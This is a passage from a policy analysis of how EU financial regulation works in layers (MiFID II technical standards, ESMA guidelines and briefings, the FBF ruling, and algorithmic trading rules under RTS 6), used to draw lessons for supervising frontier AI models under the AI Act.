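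The postponed measures include several under MiFID II and MiFIR. Regulation Tomorrow's list includes the reviews of RTS 22 (firms' trade reports to supervisors), RTS 23 (data identifying each instrument) and RTS 24 (order records). All three standards come from the first round, so firms may still be reporting in 2027 under rules that ESMA drafted in 2015. If the old rules work well enough, the delay is a benefit because firms do not have to rebuild their systems. But it also means that the part of the law meant to keep up with markets will have gone unchanged for a decade.

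CMS objects that a duty in the statute still applies when the Commission postpones the detail. A 2024 law on investment funds, for example, presumes that funds which make loans will be closed-ended, meaning that investors cannot withdraw their money on demand. A fund may be open-ended if it meets certain requirements, which a technical standard was to set, but the Commission has postponed that standard. Managers who want an open-ended fund must now work from the statute, and national authorities may interpret it differently. CMS also warns of duplicated disclosures where a postponed standard was meant to align two sustainability laws. "Non-essential" therefore means that the statute can function without the measure, though a firm's product may still depend on it.

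The postponement also raises a question about who is in charge, because some of the 115 empowerments oblige the Commission to act by a certain date. The Commission intends to propose amending or repealing these when the statutes are next revised, but until legislators agree, it will be missing deadlines they set. In 2015, in a case Sweden brought over chemicals, the EU's General Court held that the Commission had broken the law by failing to adopt delegated acts on time. A similar case seems less likely here, because the Commission consulted the Parliament and the Council before it sent the letter. But an outsider reading only the statute would not know that one of its promised standards had been put off for two years.

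If the Commission is right that a quarter of the empowerments could wait, legislators asked for too many, and drafters of other layered laws could do the same. An empowerment is easy to add during negotiations, and it can end an argument about detail by leaving the decision to somebody else. But each one adds to the queue of measures to be written later.

### What the December 2025 package would change

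On 4 December 2025, the Commission published a package on market integration and supervision that would move some supervision to ESMA and also affect Level 2 in several places. The European Parliament's *Amending certain Regulations as regards the further development of capital market integration* (2025), an official summary of the main proposal, lists "refining Level 2 empowerments" among the ways the proposal would simplify the law.

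The most relevant proposed change would let the Commission adopt an amending delegated or implementing act if ESMA provided no draft, as Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission proposes legislative package aimed at market integration and EU level supervision* (2025) reports. At present the Commission may write a technical standard without a draft from ESMA only if ESMA has missed its time limits. Simmons & Simmons' *The European Commission launches its Market Integration Package (MIP)* describes separate powers for the Commission to adopt technical standards that ESMA has not proposed. The change could help with old standards that nobody has a deadline to revise, but it would weaken the principle that experts draft first, which is one reason to trust technical standards. BILL's *Amending certain Regulations as regards the further development of capital market integration*, a bill tracker's summary,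 also mentions suspension powers in the articles on technical standards. Such a power might have sped up the withdrawal of RTS 27, but only if it covered the duty in the statute as well as the standard.

Another proposal would move the rules on trading venues from MiFID II into MiFIR, so that the 27 member states no longer have to transpose them into national law. The slow withdrawal of RTS 27 and RTS 28 shows that this would save considerable time, but changing the trading venue rules later would still require a new statute.

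Markus Ferber, the MEP responsible for the main text, proposed in June 2026 that ESMA should consider the international competitiveness of EU firms and markets whenever it drafts a technical standard. *European Parliament ECON Committee publishes draft reports on MISP package* (van den Bogart, 2026) summarises this and his other amendments. ISDA supports a competitiveness objective, provided that it ranks below financial stability and investor protection. The proposal is hard to reconcile with the rule that technical standards may not imply policy choices, because weighing investor protection against the position of EU firms abroad is a policy choice. It would also add to the analysis ESMA must complete before submitting a draft.

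After the Council settled its position in October, *Competitiveness mandate for Esma faces uphill battle* (Thiruchelvam, 2026) described the Parliament as the last chance for supporters of the competitiveness objective. The Parliament's economic committee had planned to vote on 1 December 2026, and the Parliament and the Council must then agree on a common text. When the package came out, Regulation Tomorrow expected the negotiations to last at least a year. Reforming how technical standards are changed therefore has to go through the slower Level 1 process.

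### What the time buys

The procedure gives elected politicians and national governments a veto over rules that the Commission, which voters do not choose directly, would otherwise make alone. They sometimes use the scrutiny period to contest a rule. In 2025 the Commission adopted a delegated act to simplify what companies must report under the EU's taxonomy, its official list of environmentally sustainable activities. The scrutiny period was extended, and opponents in the Parliament tabled two motions to reject the act, both of which failed. ISDA points out that the delay left companies unsure which rules governed their reports for 2025, until official guidance allowed them to choose between the old and the new. Scrutiny slowed a measure meant to help firms, but the veto would be a weak safeguard if it did not cover such measures too.

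Consultation gives officials facts they lack. Kotowski and colleagues showed how much depends on whether a regulator knows what compliance costs, and asking firms before a rule binds them is one way to find out, though an imperfect one. Firms have reasons to exaggerate their costs, and ESMA's three rounds of consultation did not prevent the best-execution reports. People who have to produce a report are more likely to answer a consultation than people who might read the report, so consultation tests a rule's burden better than its usefulness. An AI regulator could correct for this by trying out a new report with a few developers and asking the intended readers whether and how they used it.

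A technical standard treats firms equally because it is a single text that applies directly throughout the EU, so a firm in Lisbon and a firm in Helsinki have the same duty in the same words. It also applies to every firm in its scope, whatever that firm's relations with its supervisor. For frontier AI, this protection against special treatment matters more than uniformity across countries. One office supervises general-purpose models for the whole EU, which reduces the danger of 27 member states interpreting the rules differently. But with so few developers, the office could easily end up negotiating separate terms with each, and a published rule would make that harder.

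Firms also get legal certainty. They can invest in systems knowing that the rule will not change suddenly, and can challenge a supervisor who asks for something else. The supervisor can base a penalty on the standard. The December 2025 package would provide similar certainty by writing into MiFIR an exemption from publishing certain derivatives trades made on venues outside the EU. Until then, the exemption had rested only on non-binding guidance. Certainty is less valuable when the activity changes faster than the rule, because the requirements may be clear but no longer make sense.

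Much of the time, however, is not needed for consultation or the veto. The Commission took more than eight months, instead of three, to adopt the standards on best-execution reports. It adopted them in June 2016, and even a full six-month objection period would have ended in December, but they appeared in the Official Journal only at the end of March 2017. A lawmaker could keep the consultation and the veto and still save many months by asking for fewer standards, publishing each when it is ready, and giving the Commission a deadline with consequences for missing it. For example, ESMA's draft could pass automatically to the Parliament and the Council if the Commission had not decided in time, although the EU would have to reconcile this with *Meroni* and with the Treaty, which gives the Commission the power to adopt delegated acts.

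## How non-binding supervisory guidance works

ESMA can publish guidance without waiting for the Commission to adopt it or for the Parliament and the Council to decide whether to object. This makes Level 3 the easiest part of the system to change, and therefore attractive for frontier AI. The drawback is that the guidance isn't binding, though financial firms tend to follow it anyway. Whether an AI supervisor could expect the same from developers depends on why those firms comply.

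### The instruments

ESMA mainly uses six instruments under MiFID II. The article numbers in the table refer to the July 2025 version of the ESMA Regulation on EUR-Lex.

| Instrument | Legal basis | Author | Addressee | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | Article 16 | ESMA | All national authorities or all firms | Not binding, but addressees must "make every effort to comply" |
| Questions and answers | Article 16b | ESMA, or the Commission on points of legal interpretation | Anyone who applies the rule | Not binding |
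| Opinions | Articles 16a and 29 | ESMA | EU institutions or national authorities | Not binding |
| Supervisory briefings | Probably Article 29(2) | ESMA, with national authorities | Supervisors' staff | Not binding |
| Common supervisory actions | Probably Article 29(2) | ESMA, with national authorities | National authorities, which examine firms | No new duties, but authorities can enforce the existing ones |
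| Peer reviews | Article 30 | A committee of ESMA and national staff | National authorities | Published findings, with a follow-up after two years |

Guidelines are the most formal type of non-binding supervisory guidance. They must stay within the powers that legislators gave ESMA, and they may not simply repeat the law. ESMA consults the public and weighs costs and benefits "where appropriate".

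Questions and answers are less formal. Anyone may ask ESMA how a rule works in practice, in any official EU language, and ESMA publishes the answer. ESMA must pass questions that require interpreting EU law to the Commission, but these are hard to separate from practical questions, because a question about applying a rule is often partly about what the rule means. Three voting members of ESMA's Board of Supervisors can ask the board to consult the public on an answer or address the issue in a guideline instead.

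The ESMA Regulation's articles on guidance and convergence do not mention supervisory briefings or common supervisory actions. The most likely basis for both is Article 29(2), which lets ESMA develop new "convergence tools". In a briefing, such as the one on algorithmic trading of February 2026, ESMA suggests what supervisors should look for. Firms also read briefings to learn what an inspector is likely to ask. In a common supervisory action, national authorities examine the same subject over the same period with a shared method. Cyprus Mail's *ESMA highlights drive for deeper EU capital market integration* (2025) reported that ESMA was planning one on conflicts of interest under MiFID II.

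In a peer review, a committee examines an authority's resources and independence, how it applies the law and ESMA's guidelines, and how it penalises firms that break the rules.

### Comply or explain

Only guidelines and recommendations, which are guidelines for particular authorities or firms, trigger the duty to comply or explain. It works as follows:

1. ESMA publishes the guideline. Its Board of Supervisors, on which the heads of the national authorities sit, has already approved the text.
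2. Within two months, each authority tells ESMA whether it complies, intends to comply or does not. The form for this reply, ESMA's *Confirmation of compliance with guidelines* (2020), also lets an authority reject only part of a guideline or explain that it does not apply in its country.
3. An authority that does not comply must give ESMA its reasons.
4. ESMA publishes the fact that the authority does not comply. It decides case by case whether to publish the reasons as well, and warns the authority beforehand.
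5. An authority that complies builds the guideline into its supervision. According to ESMA's *Compliance and reporting obligations*, it should do so even for guidelines that are mainly for firms.

Firms do not have to reply unless the guideline itself requires them to report whether they comply.

A guideline of April 2022 covers the appropriateness test, which requires a firm selling a product without giving advice to check that the client has the knowledge and experience to understand it. ESMA's *Guidelines compliance table* (2026), dated 23 July, records a "yes" to compliance with it from all 27 member states and from Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. With narrow exceptions, ESMA counts an authority as non-compliant if it still only "intends" to comply after the guideline has started to apply.

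The authorities report on themselves and helped write the guideline, so compliance by thirty out of thirty is less impressive than it looks. The table also doesn't show how many firms follow the guideline. The authorities' comments describe very different ways of complying. Belgium's authority simply notified ESMA. Poland's wrote to investment firms that it expected them to follow the guideline from its start date. Hungary's issued its own recommendation, and Romania's amended one of its regulations, publishing the change in November 2023, almost nineteen months after the date of the guideline. A Romanian firm may therefore have a binding national rule where a Belgian firm has only its supervisor's expectations.

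### Why firms follow guidance that does not bind them

A guideline usually reaches firms through their national authority. Luxembourg's financial supervisor, the CSSF, takes the view in *EBA and ESMA Guidelines and Recommendations* that a guideline does not apply directly in a member state until the authority there has notified its compliance. Finland's supervisor, FIN-FSA, puts more weight on the EU regulation, pointing out in *Guidelines and recommendations issued by European Supervisory Authorities* that the duty to make every effort to comply comes straight from the regulation and covers firms as well as authorities. In both countries, firms can expect their supervisor to use a guideline it has accepted.

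Spain's authority applies that expectation by writing into its inspection procedure that it will take account of every ESMA guideline with which it has confirmed compliance. Its inspectors will therefore consider such a guideline even if the firm disagrees with it.

A firm that departs from a guideline also has to justify its own method in practice. For example, a firm that follows ESMA's suitability guidelines can cite them when an inspector asks how it assesses clients, but a firm that relies on clients' own ratings of their abilities, which the guidelines discourage, has to show that its method still meets Article 54 of the delegated regulation. The burden of proof does not formally shift, and the supervisor must still base any penalty on a binding rule. But preparing the argument takes time and legal advice, and the argument may fail. Many firms will probably find it cheaper to follow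 the guideline, even if they think their own method is as good.

National authorities also have more freedom to depart from guidelines than from the law. Under Article 17 of the ESMA Regulation, ESMA can investigate an authority that fails to apply a statute or a technical standard, which can lead to a binding decision. The article does not list guidelines. An authority that rejects a guideline risks publicity and awkward questions in a peer review, but ESMA cannot overrule it unless it has also misapplied the underlying law.

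### Can a firm challenge a guideline in court?

The leading case on this is *Fédération bancaire française v Autorité de contrôle prudentiel et de résolution* (C-911/19, 2021), decided by the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU). In March 2016 the European Banking Authority (EBA) issued guidelines on how banks should design, test and monitor the products they sell to consumers. In September 2017 the French banking supervisor, the ACPR, announced on its website that it complied with the guidelines and that they applied to the institutions it supervised. The French Banking Federation asked France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, to annul that notice, arguing that the EBA had no power to issue the guidelines. The Conseil d'État referred the question to the CJEU.

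The Court held that nobody can bring a direct action to annul such guidelines, because this action applies only to acts meant to have binding legal effects. The EBA had written its guidelines in mostly non-mandatory terms, and authorities could depart from them if they gave reasons. The Court said legislators had given the EBA a power "to exhort and to persuade".

A firm or trade association can still challenge a guideline through a national court, as the FBF did. If the guideline's validity matters to a genuine dispute, the national court can ask the Court of Justice for a preliminary ruling on it. EU law does not require the challenger to show that the guideline concerns it directly and individually, a test that private parties often fail when they go to the EU courts themselves.

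The Court then held that an agency such as the EBA may issue guidelines only as far as legislators have expressly provided, and that guidelines outside those limits are invalid even though nobody has to obey them. The Court's reasons were partly practical. Guidelines can lead supervisors to press banks to change their practices significantly, and national courts must take them into consideration. If the EBA could issue guidelines on any subject, it could also upset the division of powers between the EU's institutions.

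The Court set a strict test and found that the EBA had passed it. Of the laws the EBA relied on, only a directive on mortgages had a provision on the governance of retail banking products, as the Conseil d'État had pointed out, but the others required sound governance and risk controls. A bank that sells badly designed products may have to pay compensation and penalties, so the Court accepted that guidelines on product design helped to apply those general duties. Three months earlier, Bobek (2021), in *Opinion of Advocate General Bobek*, had advised the Court that the EBA lacked the power to issue them.

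Academic lawyers criticised the judgment. Oxford Law's *The Remains of the Day* (2022) argues that the Court got around the wording of the individual provisions by relying on the EBA's general objectives. A case note, *Case C-911/19 Fédération Bancaire Française*, calls the reasoning "rather ambiguous", since the Court treated the guidelines as having no binding effects and then reviewed them anyway. Gentile (2021) finds loopholes in the concept of "legally binding effects". The first objection seems stronger than the second, because a strict test does little to restrain an agency if almost any broad duty in a statute can satisfy it. As for the second, if guidelines change what banks do, courts have good reason to check whether the agency had the power to issue them.

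ESMA's power to issue guidelines has nearly the same wording as the EBA's, so the judgment should apply to ESMA as well. However, the remedy is slow. The FBF got its answer more than five years after the EBA issued the guidelines. The remedy also depends on whether the national court refers the case to the Court of Justice. When the FBF later challenged EBA guidelines again, the Conseil d'État did not refer the case (Quelhas, *The hazards of ESAs guidelines judicial review*).

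### When guidance works like law

The main criticism of Level 3 is that guidance becomes law in practice without the scrutiny that law receives. ESMA can issue a guideline without the Commission's approval or the risk of a veto, and it has sometimes skipped public consultation. Better Regulation's *Guidelines tracker* lists guidelines on securities depositories from 2018 that ESMA issued without consulting, on the ground that the law did not require a consultation where it was unnecessary. Since a 2019 reform, ESMA has had to give reasons when it skips a consultation.

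Defenders reply that guidance is quicker to write and revise, and that it brings national practice closer together. ESMA's Securities and Markets Stakeholder Group's *Own initiative report on the future of supervision for EU financial markets* (2026) cites a European Central Bank paper's count of 52 national authorities supervising the EU's capital markets, under 16 set-ups. Without common guidance, a firm active in several countries might have to follow several interpretations of the same rule. Legislators have accepted that a lack of guidance can do harm. Article 9a of the ESMA Regulation lists it among the reasons for a no-action letter, a formal warning from ESMA that applying a rule would cause serious problems.

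The claim about speed is right about the procedure, but guidelines do not always appear quickly. ESMA's guideline on appropriateness is dated more than four years after MiFID II began to apply. Once ESMA has decided to change a guideline, however, it can do so without the months that a technical standard spends with the Commission, the Parliament and the Council. The varied responses to the same guideline show that the claim about national differences is only partly right. Arnal's complaint that "soft obligations" differ from country to country also suggests this.

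A guideline remains guidance if a firm can choose another method and persuade an inspector that it meets the statute. If inspectors reject every alternative, the guideline has become a rule and should go through Level 2.

### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Some recent proposals would limit Level 3 guidance. The *SMSG own initiative report on simplification* (2025), from ESMA's Securities and Markets Stakeholder Group, argues that guidelines should clarify the law, not add mandatory requirements. Where feasible, the group would like ESMA to make supervision consistent through other means, including enforcement, instead of writing more guidelines and Q&As. ESMA is reviewing its guidelines and technical standards for ways to simplify them.

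In its 2026 report, ESMA's Securities and Markets Stakeholder Group also suggested that ESMA should assess how a new guideline, opinion or technical standard is likely to affect the attractiveness of EU markets before publishing it, and give equal weight to an assessment of the effect on individual investors. EuropeanIssuers, which represents companies with listed shares, wants a competitiveness mandate to govern ESMA's work on guidelines. These checks would partly address the complaint about scrutiny, but they would also make Level 3 somewhat slower.

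The European Commission's package of December 2025 would give ESMA more power over the national authorities that apply the rules. In its communication on the package, the Commission proposed strengthening peer reviews and letting ESMA require those authorities to seek its opinion. ESMA could also require corrective action where it found serious shortcomings in supervision.

The stakeholder group also supports giving ESMA "binding interpretative mechanisms". These could settle disagreements between authorities much faster than a court. But the Court of Justice treated the EBA's guidelines as non-binding largely because authorities could depart from them. If ESMA's interpretations bound authorities or firms, those affected would have a strong case for a direct right to challenge those interpretations, and the Parliament and the Council would have reason to ask for a veto.

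### What guidance on frontier AI would need

Guidance on frontier AI could have a similar effect if it rested on a binding duty. ESMA's suitability guidelines matter because the law itself prohibits firms from giving unsuitable advice. If an AI supervisor recommended a way of testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon, but no law required developers to control that danger, a developer could ignore the recommendation without having to explain why. After the FBF case, even a fairly general duty to manage serious risks could probably support detailed guidance on how to do so, without the duty having to mention the test.

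The supervisor would also have to be a credible inspector. Investment firms follow guidelines partly because the supervisor may inspect their client files. An AI supervisor would need the legal right to examine a developer's models and test records, staff who can tell a sound test from a poor one, and penalties large enough to matter to a very rich company. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and the Commission's guidelines on the AI Act depend on the same conditions.

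Under the ESMA Regulation, the national authorities that supervise most of the firms must comply with ESMA's guidelines or explain why they don't. A single AI supervisor would have no national authorities beneath it, but it could apply the same rule to developers, much as ESMA can already write a guideline that requires firms to report whether they comply. A developer that had found a better test than the one in the guidance could then use it and explain why, and the supervisor could update the guidance for everyone else. The supervisor would have to check these explanations by repeating some of the tests itself, since a developer with a weak test has a strong incentive to describe it as a better one.

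## Algorithmic trading: one duty followed from statute to guidance on AI

Some trading programs on Europe's markets now use machine learning, so MiFID II already governs one use of AI. Neither the statute nor the technical standard beneath it mentions AI, but ESMA linked the rules to AI in a supervisory briefing in February 2026. Algorithmic trading is therefore a good test of whether layered rules work for technology they were not written to cover.

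### The definition and Article 17

Under MiFID II, trading is algorithmic if a computer program automatically decides some feature of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, with little or no human intervention. A system that only passes orders to an exchange does not count. ESMA's *MiFID II/MiFIR review report on Algorithmic Trading* (2021) explains how the lower levels refine this definition. A delegated regulation specifies what limited human intervention means. ESMA's published answers exclude a program that only alerts a trader to an opportunity, as long as no algorithm then carries out the trade.

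The definition depends on what a program decides rather than how it works, so it covers a neural network as well as a list of if-then rules. When algorithms spread to bond trading, the duties applied there without any change in the law. On the trading venues ESMA surveyed, almost no bond trading was algorithmic until 2019, but in the third quarter of that year about 80% was.

MiFID II sets out the duties in Article 17, *Algorithmic trading*. A firm must have "effective systems and risk controls suitable to the business it operates". Its systems must be resilient, operate within limits, and not send erroneous orders or contribute to a disorderly market. The firm must test them fully, monitor them properly and have a plan for when they fail. It must also tell its national authority that it uses algorithmic trading, and the authority can ask at any time for more information about the algorithms.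 A firm that lets clients send orders through its own connection to a venue must make sure those clients comply too.

The article does not define a full test or specify how tight the limits should be. Instead, paragraph 7 required ESMA to draft technical standards on the details.

### What RTS 6 adds

The main standard is RTS 6, formally the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017). It belongs to the first round of standards, which ESMA drafted in 2015. ESMA's stakeholder group is meant to bring in consumers and academics, but it chose not to advise on these rules because the subject was too technical, according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 19.7.2016* (2016), the text as adopted.

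| Aim in Article 17 | Main requirements in RTS 6 |
|---|---|
| Full testing | Test algorithms away from live trading, and check that they work with the venue's systems. A person chosen by senior management approves each launch and each substantial update. |
| Limits and no erroneous orders | Before launch, cap the number of instruments, orders and venues, and the size of positions. Before each order goes out, block prices outside a set range, unusually large orders and excessive messages. |
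| Proper monitoring | The trader and an independent risk function watch trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds. |
| Dealing with failure | Be able to cancel any or all unexecuted orders at once, using what the standard calls a "kill functionality". |
| Continued compliance | Carry out a self-assessment every year, with a stress test at twice the highest volumes of the previous six months. |

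Most of these requirements set a procedure and leave the numbers to the firm. Every firm must block orders at extreme prices, for example, but it decides which prices are extreme. The stress test is one of the few requirements for which the standard sets a figure, and some firms told ESMA that it was too rigid. They wanted to choose realistic scenarios instead of relying on the last six months, and cited the market turmoil at the start of the pandemic. Firms naturally prefer discretion, but their objection was reasonable, because twice the peak may be an easy test after a quiet half-year.

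The controls on orders also work without any knowledge of the program behind an order. If an order is ten times the permitted size, the filter stops it whether the cause was a typing error, a faulty rule or a neural network. This is a major reason a standard drafted in 2015 can apply to AI.

### The 2021 review and what came of it

MiFID II required the Commission to report on the algorithmic trading rules by March 2020, after consulting ESMA. Brexit and the pandemic delayed the work, and ESMA delivered its review in September 2021. ESMA concluded that the provisions generally worked well and proposed no substantial revision. It acknowledged that respondents thought the testing rules had met their objectives.

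That verdict relied heavily on what market participants told ESMA. Many pointed out that EU markets had performed well during the pandemic, but this does not show that the rules were the reason. Firms that have already paid to comply with rules also have a reason to want to keep them.

Later evidence was less favourable. In 2022 the Nordic markets suffered a flash crash, a sudden and brief collapse in prices. ESMA and the national authorities responded by jointly examining firms' pre-trade controls in 2024. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) reports that most firms had built such controls into their trading, but often applied them differently and not always robustly. RTS 6 had thus been more successful in getting firms to install the controls than in making sure they worked well.

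In the 2021 review, ESMA recommended three main changes to RTS 6:

- Firms would use a common template to notify authorities of algorithmic trading.
- The testing rules would state outcomes, such as not adding to excess volatility, and leave firms more freedom over the method.
- The self-assessment would become a more thorough exercise every two years, and firms would have to send it to their authority.

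ESMA decided not to vary the rules with the complexity of the algorithm. That would have required defining a complex algorithm, which ESMA thought particularly difficult while the technology was changing so fast. It also dropped its own proposal to define "disorderly trading conditions", leaving the term broad because a definition might miss risks from new systems.

None of the three changes seems to have become law. The legal database Better Regulation lists only one version of the European Commission's text, dated March 2017. In February 2026, ESMA still described the self-assessment as annual and the testing rules as detailed prescriptions. It had encouraged firms to use the notification template voluntarily, so the template could have some effect without an amendment. The other two changes had to wait for a review of the standard, for which ESMA gave no date.

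The delay may not have done much harm, because a self-assessment every two years would have made firms check their systems less often just as more of them were adopting AI. But the standard stayed the same for more than four years after the agency that drafted it recommended changing it.

### How the 2026 briefing brings in AI

ESMA published the briefing on 26 February 2026 to make supervision more consistent, particularly on governance, testing and outsourcing. Like other briefings, it is not binding. ESMA acknowledges that neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 specifically addresses AI, so it relies on two existing provisions of RTS 6.

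Firms must already assess their trading algorithms and how they govern them every year, and ESMA wants authorities to check whether this self-assessment takes account of AI. This is a modest step, because a firm can hardly review a trading system without reviewing the machine-learning model inside it.

The other provision requires compliance staff to have "at least a general understanding" of how the firm's algorithms work. ESMA concludes from this that the algorithms should be explainable and that the firm must be able to explain how AI affects their decisions, which goes considerably further. A compliance officer can know what data a neural network uses, how the firm trained it and when it tends to fail, without being able to say why it sold a particular share at 10:32. CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* notes that many AI tools may not be explainable. ESMA's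 reading would add little if inspectors asked only for the general understanding. But if they demanded reasons for individual trades, they could in effect prohibit some models through a document that no legislator had a chance to veto.

#### Small updates that add up

RTS 6 requires new tests after a "substantial update" and a review before a "material change", but defines neither term. ESMA treats both as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risks or compliance with the rules. Its examples include new decision rules, a move into another market, a different data supplier, and retraining a machine-learning component.

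ESMA also warns twice that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. For example, if a firm retrained a model every week and each version placed orders 1% larger than the last, no single update would look important, but orders would be 68% larger after a year. The firm would miss this growth if it compared each version only with the previous one, so it should also compare each version with the last one it fully tested. ESMA does not prescribe that comparison or say how much drift is too much. Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence* also advises firms to assess the cumulative effect of their changes.

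The definition and the warning are not fully consistent. Under the definition, a firm that retrains a model every night would have to run a full set of tests every night, because almost any retraining "may alter" the model's behaviour. Yet the warning about accumulation makes sense only if some updates are too small to need testing on their own. ESMA softens the problem by calling it good practice to "consider" retesting after the changes it lists. A firm and its supervisor could still disagree about whether a particular update needed a test, and the briefing would not resolve the disagreement.

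#### Signals that vary

A trading signal is a prediction or instruction that a trading program acts on, such as a forecast that a share will rise. ESMA observes that some firms now produce signals with deep learning, reinforcement learning or generative AI and pass them to a conventional trading program, often with no human in between. A firm may have tested the conventional program well but not the model that produces its signals.

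When setting their pre-trade controls, firms should therefore consider the full range of signals their systems might act on, and whether the technology producing them is deterministic. A non-deterministic system may give different outputs for the same input, so a good test result is weaker evidence of how it will behave in the market than it would be for a deterministic system. In practice, a firm would need to set its limits for the worst signal the model could plausibly send, not for a typical one.

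ESMA divides the limits into hard blocks, which stop an order and which traders may not override on their own, and soft blocks, which warn a trader and can be overridden. RTS 6 requires the hard blocks, and ESMA strongly recommends the soft ones. If a program splits a large order into many small ones, the firm must check the total as well as each part. Otherwise a program stuck in a loop could send thousands of orders that each pass the check.

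#### Algorithms bought from others

A firm that buys or outsources an algorithm remains "fully and solely responsible" for compliance, according to ESMA. It must understand how the algorithm works, have access to test records, and be able to suspend trading without the supplier's consent. It should also help set the pre-trade limits instead of accepting the supplier's. If the supplier is outside the EU and has no authorisation as an investment firm there, the EU firm alone answers to the supervisor.

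This stops a firm from blaming its supplier, but does not guarantee that the firm can do what the rules require. During the 2021 review, respondents told ESMA that intellectual property rights sometimes kept them from getting the code and data they needed for testing, and that they could not easily make sure an unregulated supplier had run its own tests. ESMA answered that the contract can oblige the supplier to meet technical requirements that the firm cannot meet itself. A large bank may be able to negotiate such a contract with a small software company, but a small trading firm would have much less chance of getting one from the developer of a leading general-purpose model.

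If one company's algorithm generates an order and another company executes it, ESMA holds the executing company responsible. CMS finds it unclear how this would work in practice and whether ESMA meant it only for outsourced trading.

### Did the old duties keep up?

In one sense the existing rules were enough, because supervisors needed no new statute or technical standard when machine learning entered this regulated activity. A firm whose neural network flooded an exchange with erroneous orders in 2019 would have breached Article 17, as would a firm whose spreadsheet did the same. The rules also gave supervisors a right to information and a yearly document to examine, and required firms to be able to cancel their orders. The briefing's treatment of AI could be short because these rules already covered so much.

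Guidance also let ESMA respond without amending RTS 6. ESMA can revise the briefing too, as it noted in its announcement (ESMA, 2026). The Central Bank of Ireland's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) brought the briefing to firms' attention in April, and the law firm CMS advises firms to treat it as a clear statement of what supervisors expect. Law firms have an interest in encouraging such caution, but firms will have their own reason to be cautious if inspectors use the briefing.

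On the other hand, the clarification came about eight years after the rules began to apply, and the technology was not new even when they did. *AI Governance in Algorithmic Trading* (Azzutti, 2024) dates the use of conventional machine learning in published research on computational finance to about 2000, and that of deep learning to about 2010. Trading firms may have adopted the methods later, but both were in the literature before legislators passed MiFID II, and ESMA could have dealt with them in its 2021 review. Until 2026, a firm that retrained its model every week had no common EU guidance on when retraining required a new test.

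It is hard to say how much harm the wait for guidance caused. Azzutti considers the concrete threats from AI trading relatively underexplored, and ESMA does not attribute the Nordic crash to AI. The wording of RTS 6 had always allowed firms to treat retraining as a substantial update. Firms that preferred not to do so were the most likely to benefit from the lack of guidance, and the briefing still gives supervisors no new ground for penalising them.

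The success may also be partly due to the nature of trading, since an order has a price and a size that a filter can check before the order leaves the firm. There is no similar measure of danger for a general-purpose model's answer to a chemistry question, and the developer cannot cancel the answer once somebody has read it. Broad duties could still cover a frontier model, but its developer would find it much harder to build the equivalent of a price limit.

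### Comparison with the AI Act's high-risk duties

Apart from outright bans, the EU AI Act's strictest rules for AI systems apply to those it classifies as high-risk, such as systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Trading is not on the high-risk list. ESMA notes that a trading system that meets the Act's definition of AI may have to comply with transparency duties if it interacts directly with people, but that most of the Act's detailed requirements do not apply to it. The list is reviewed every year, and CMS warns that adding trading to it could harm the competitiveness of EU markets.

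Azzutti compares the duties of firms that use trading algorithms under MiFID II with those of providers of high-risk systems under the AI Act, and finds the AI Act more prescriptive and potentially superior. He is particularly concerned that newer forms of machine learning create new risks of market manipulation, and that their opacity makes it hard to hold anyone accountable. He suggests replicating the Act's risk-based approach within algorithmic trading, so that riskier uses of AI would face stricter rules, rather than simply adding trading to the Act's high-risk list.

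The two sets of rules are detailed in different places:

| | MiFID II and RTS 6 | AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | The firm that trades | The provider of the system, with lighter duties for the user |
| Training data | No specific rules | Requirements on quality, relevance and possible bias |
| Check before use | The firm's own tests and internal approval | A conformity assessment, which the provider often carries out itself |
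| Controls during use | Specific limits on orders, with alerts within five seconds | General duties on human oversight, accuracy and robustness |
| Stopping the system | Immediate cancellation of orders | A means for the human overseer to stop the system safely |

The AI Act regulates more closely how a provider builds a system, while RTS 6 is more exact about what a firm must do once the system is running. Azzutti's conclusion is therefore more persuasive for training data and documentation than for live trading, where a general duty of human oversight would be a poor substitute for an automatic limit. The Act would also put duties on the supplier, who usually knows most about the model, which would help with the problem of bought-in algorithms that MiFID II leaves to contracts.

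The AI Act also covers continual learning in Article 43, which lets the provider of a high-risk system plan and document later changes at the first conformity assessment. If the system keeps learning after its release, the provider needs a new assessment only for a substantial modification that goes beyond those changes. ESMA's briefing contains no such arrangement for trading firms, although one would reduce the uncertainty about nightly retraining. ESMA could recommend one in a revised briefing, but firms could rely on it with confidence only if the Commission added it to RTS 6.

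## The layers that the EU AI Act already applies to frontier models

Frontier models fall under a different chapter of the AI Act from the high-risk systems that Azzutti compared with trading algorithms. The Parliament and the Council added this chapter while negotiating the Commission's 2021 proposal. *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (Bertuzzi, 2026) traces the addition to the launch of ChatGPT in 2022. The chapter sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, and the AI Office supervises them. Its instruments fit the four levels fairly well, except for one that has no equivalent in MiFID II.

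| Level | MiFID II | AI Act, for frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| 1: statute | A directive and a regulation | Articles 53 and 55 of the Act, which is a regulation |
| 2: binding detail | Delegated acts, and technical standards that ESMA drafts | Delegated and implementing acts that the Commission drafts |
| No equivalent in MiFID II | None | Harmonised standards from private bodies, which are voluntary but carry a legal benefit |
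| 3: non-binding detail | ESMA's guidelines, answers and briefings | The Code of Practice and the Commission's guidelines |
| 4: enforcement | National authorities | The AI Office, for the whole EU |

### The duties in the statute

Article 53 applies to all providers of general-purpose models, usually the companies that developed them. The European Commission's official online text, *Article 53*, sets out four main duties. A provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose systemic risk.

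Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, which the Act identifies partly by the computing power used to train them. The text is in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave
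- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
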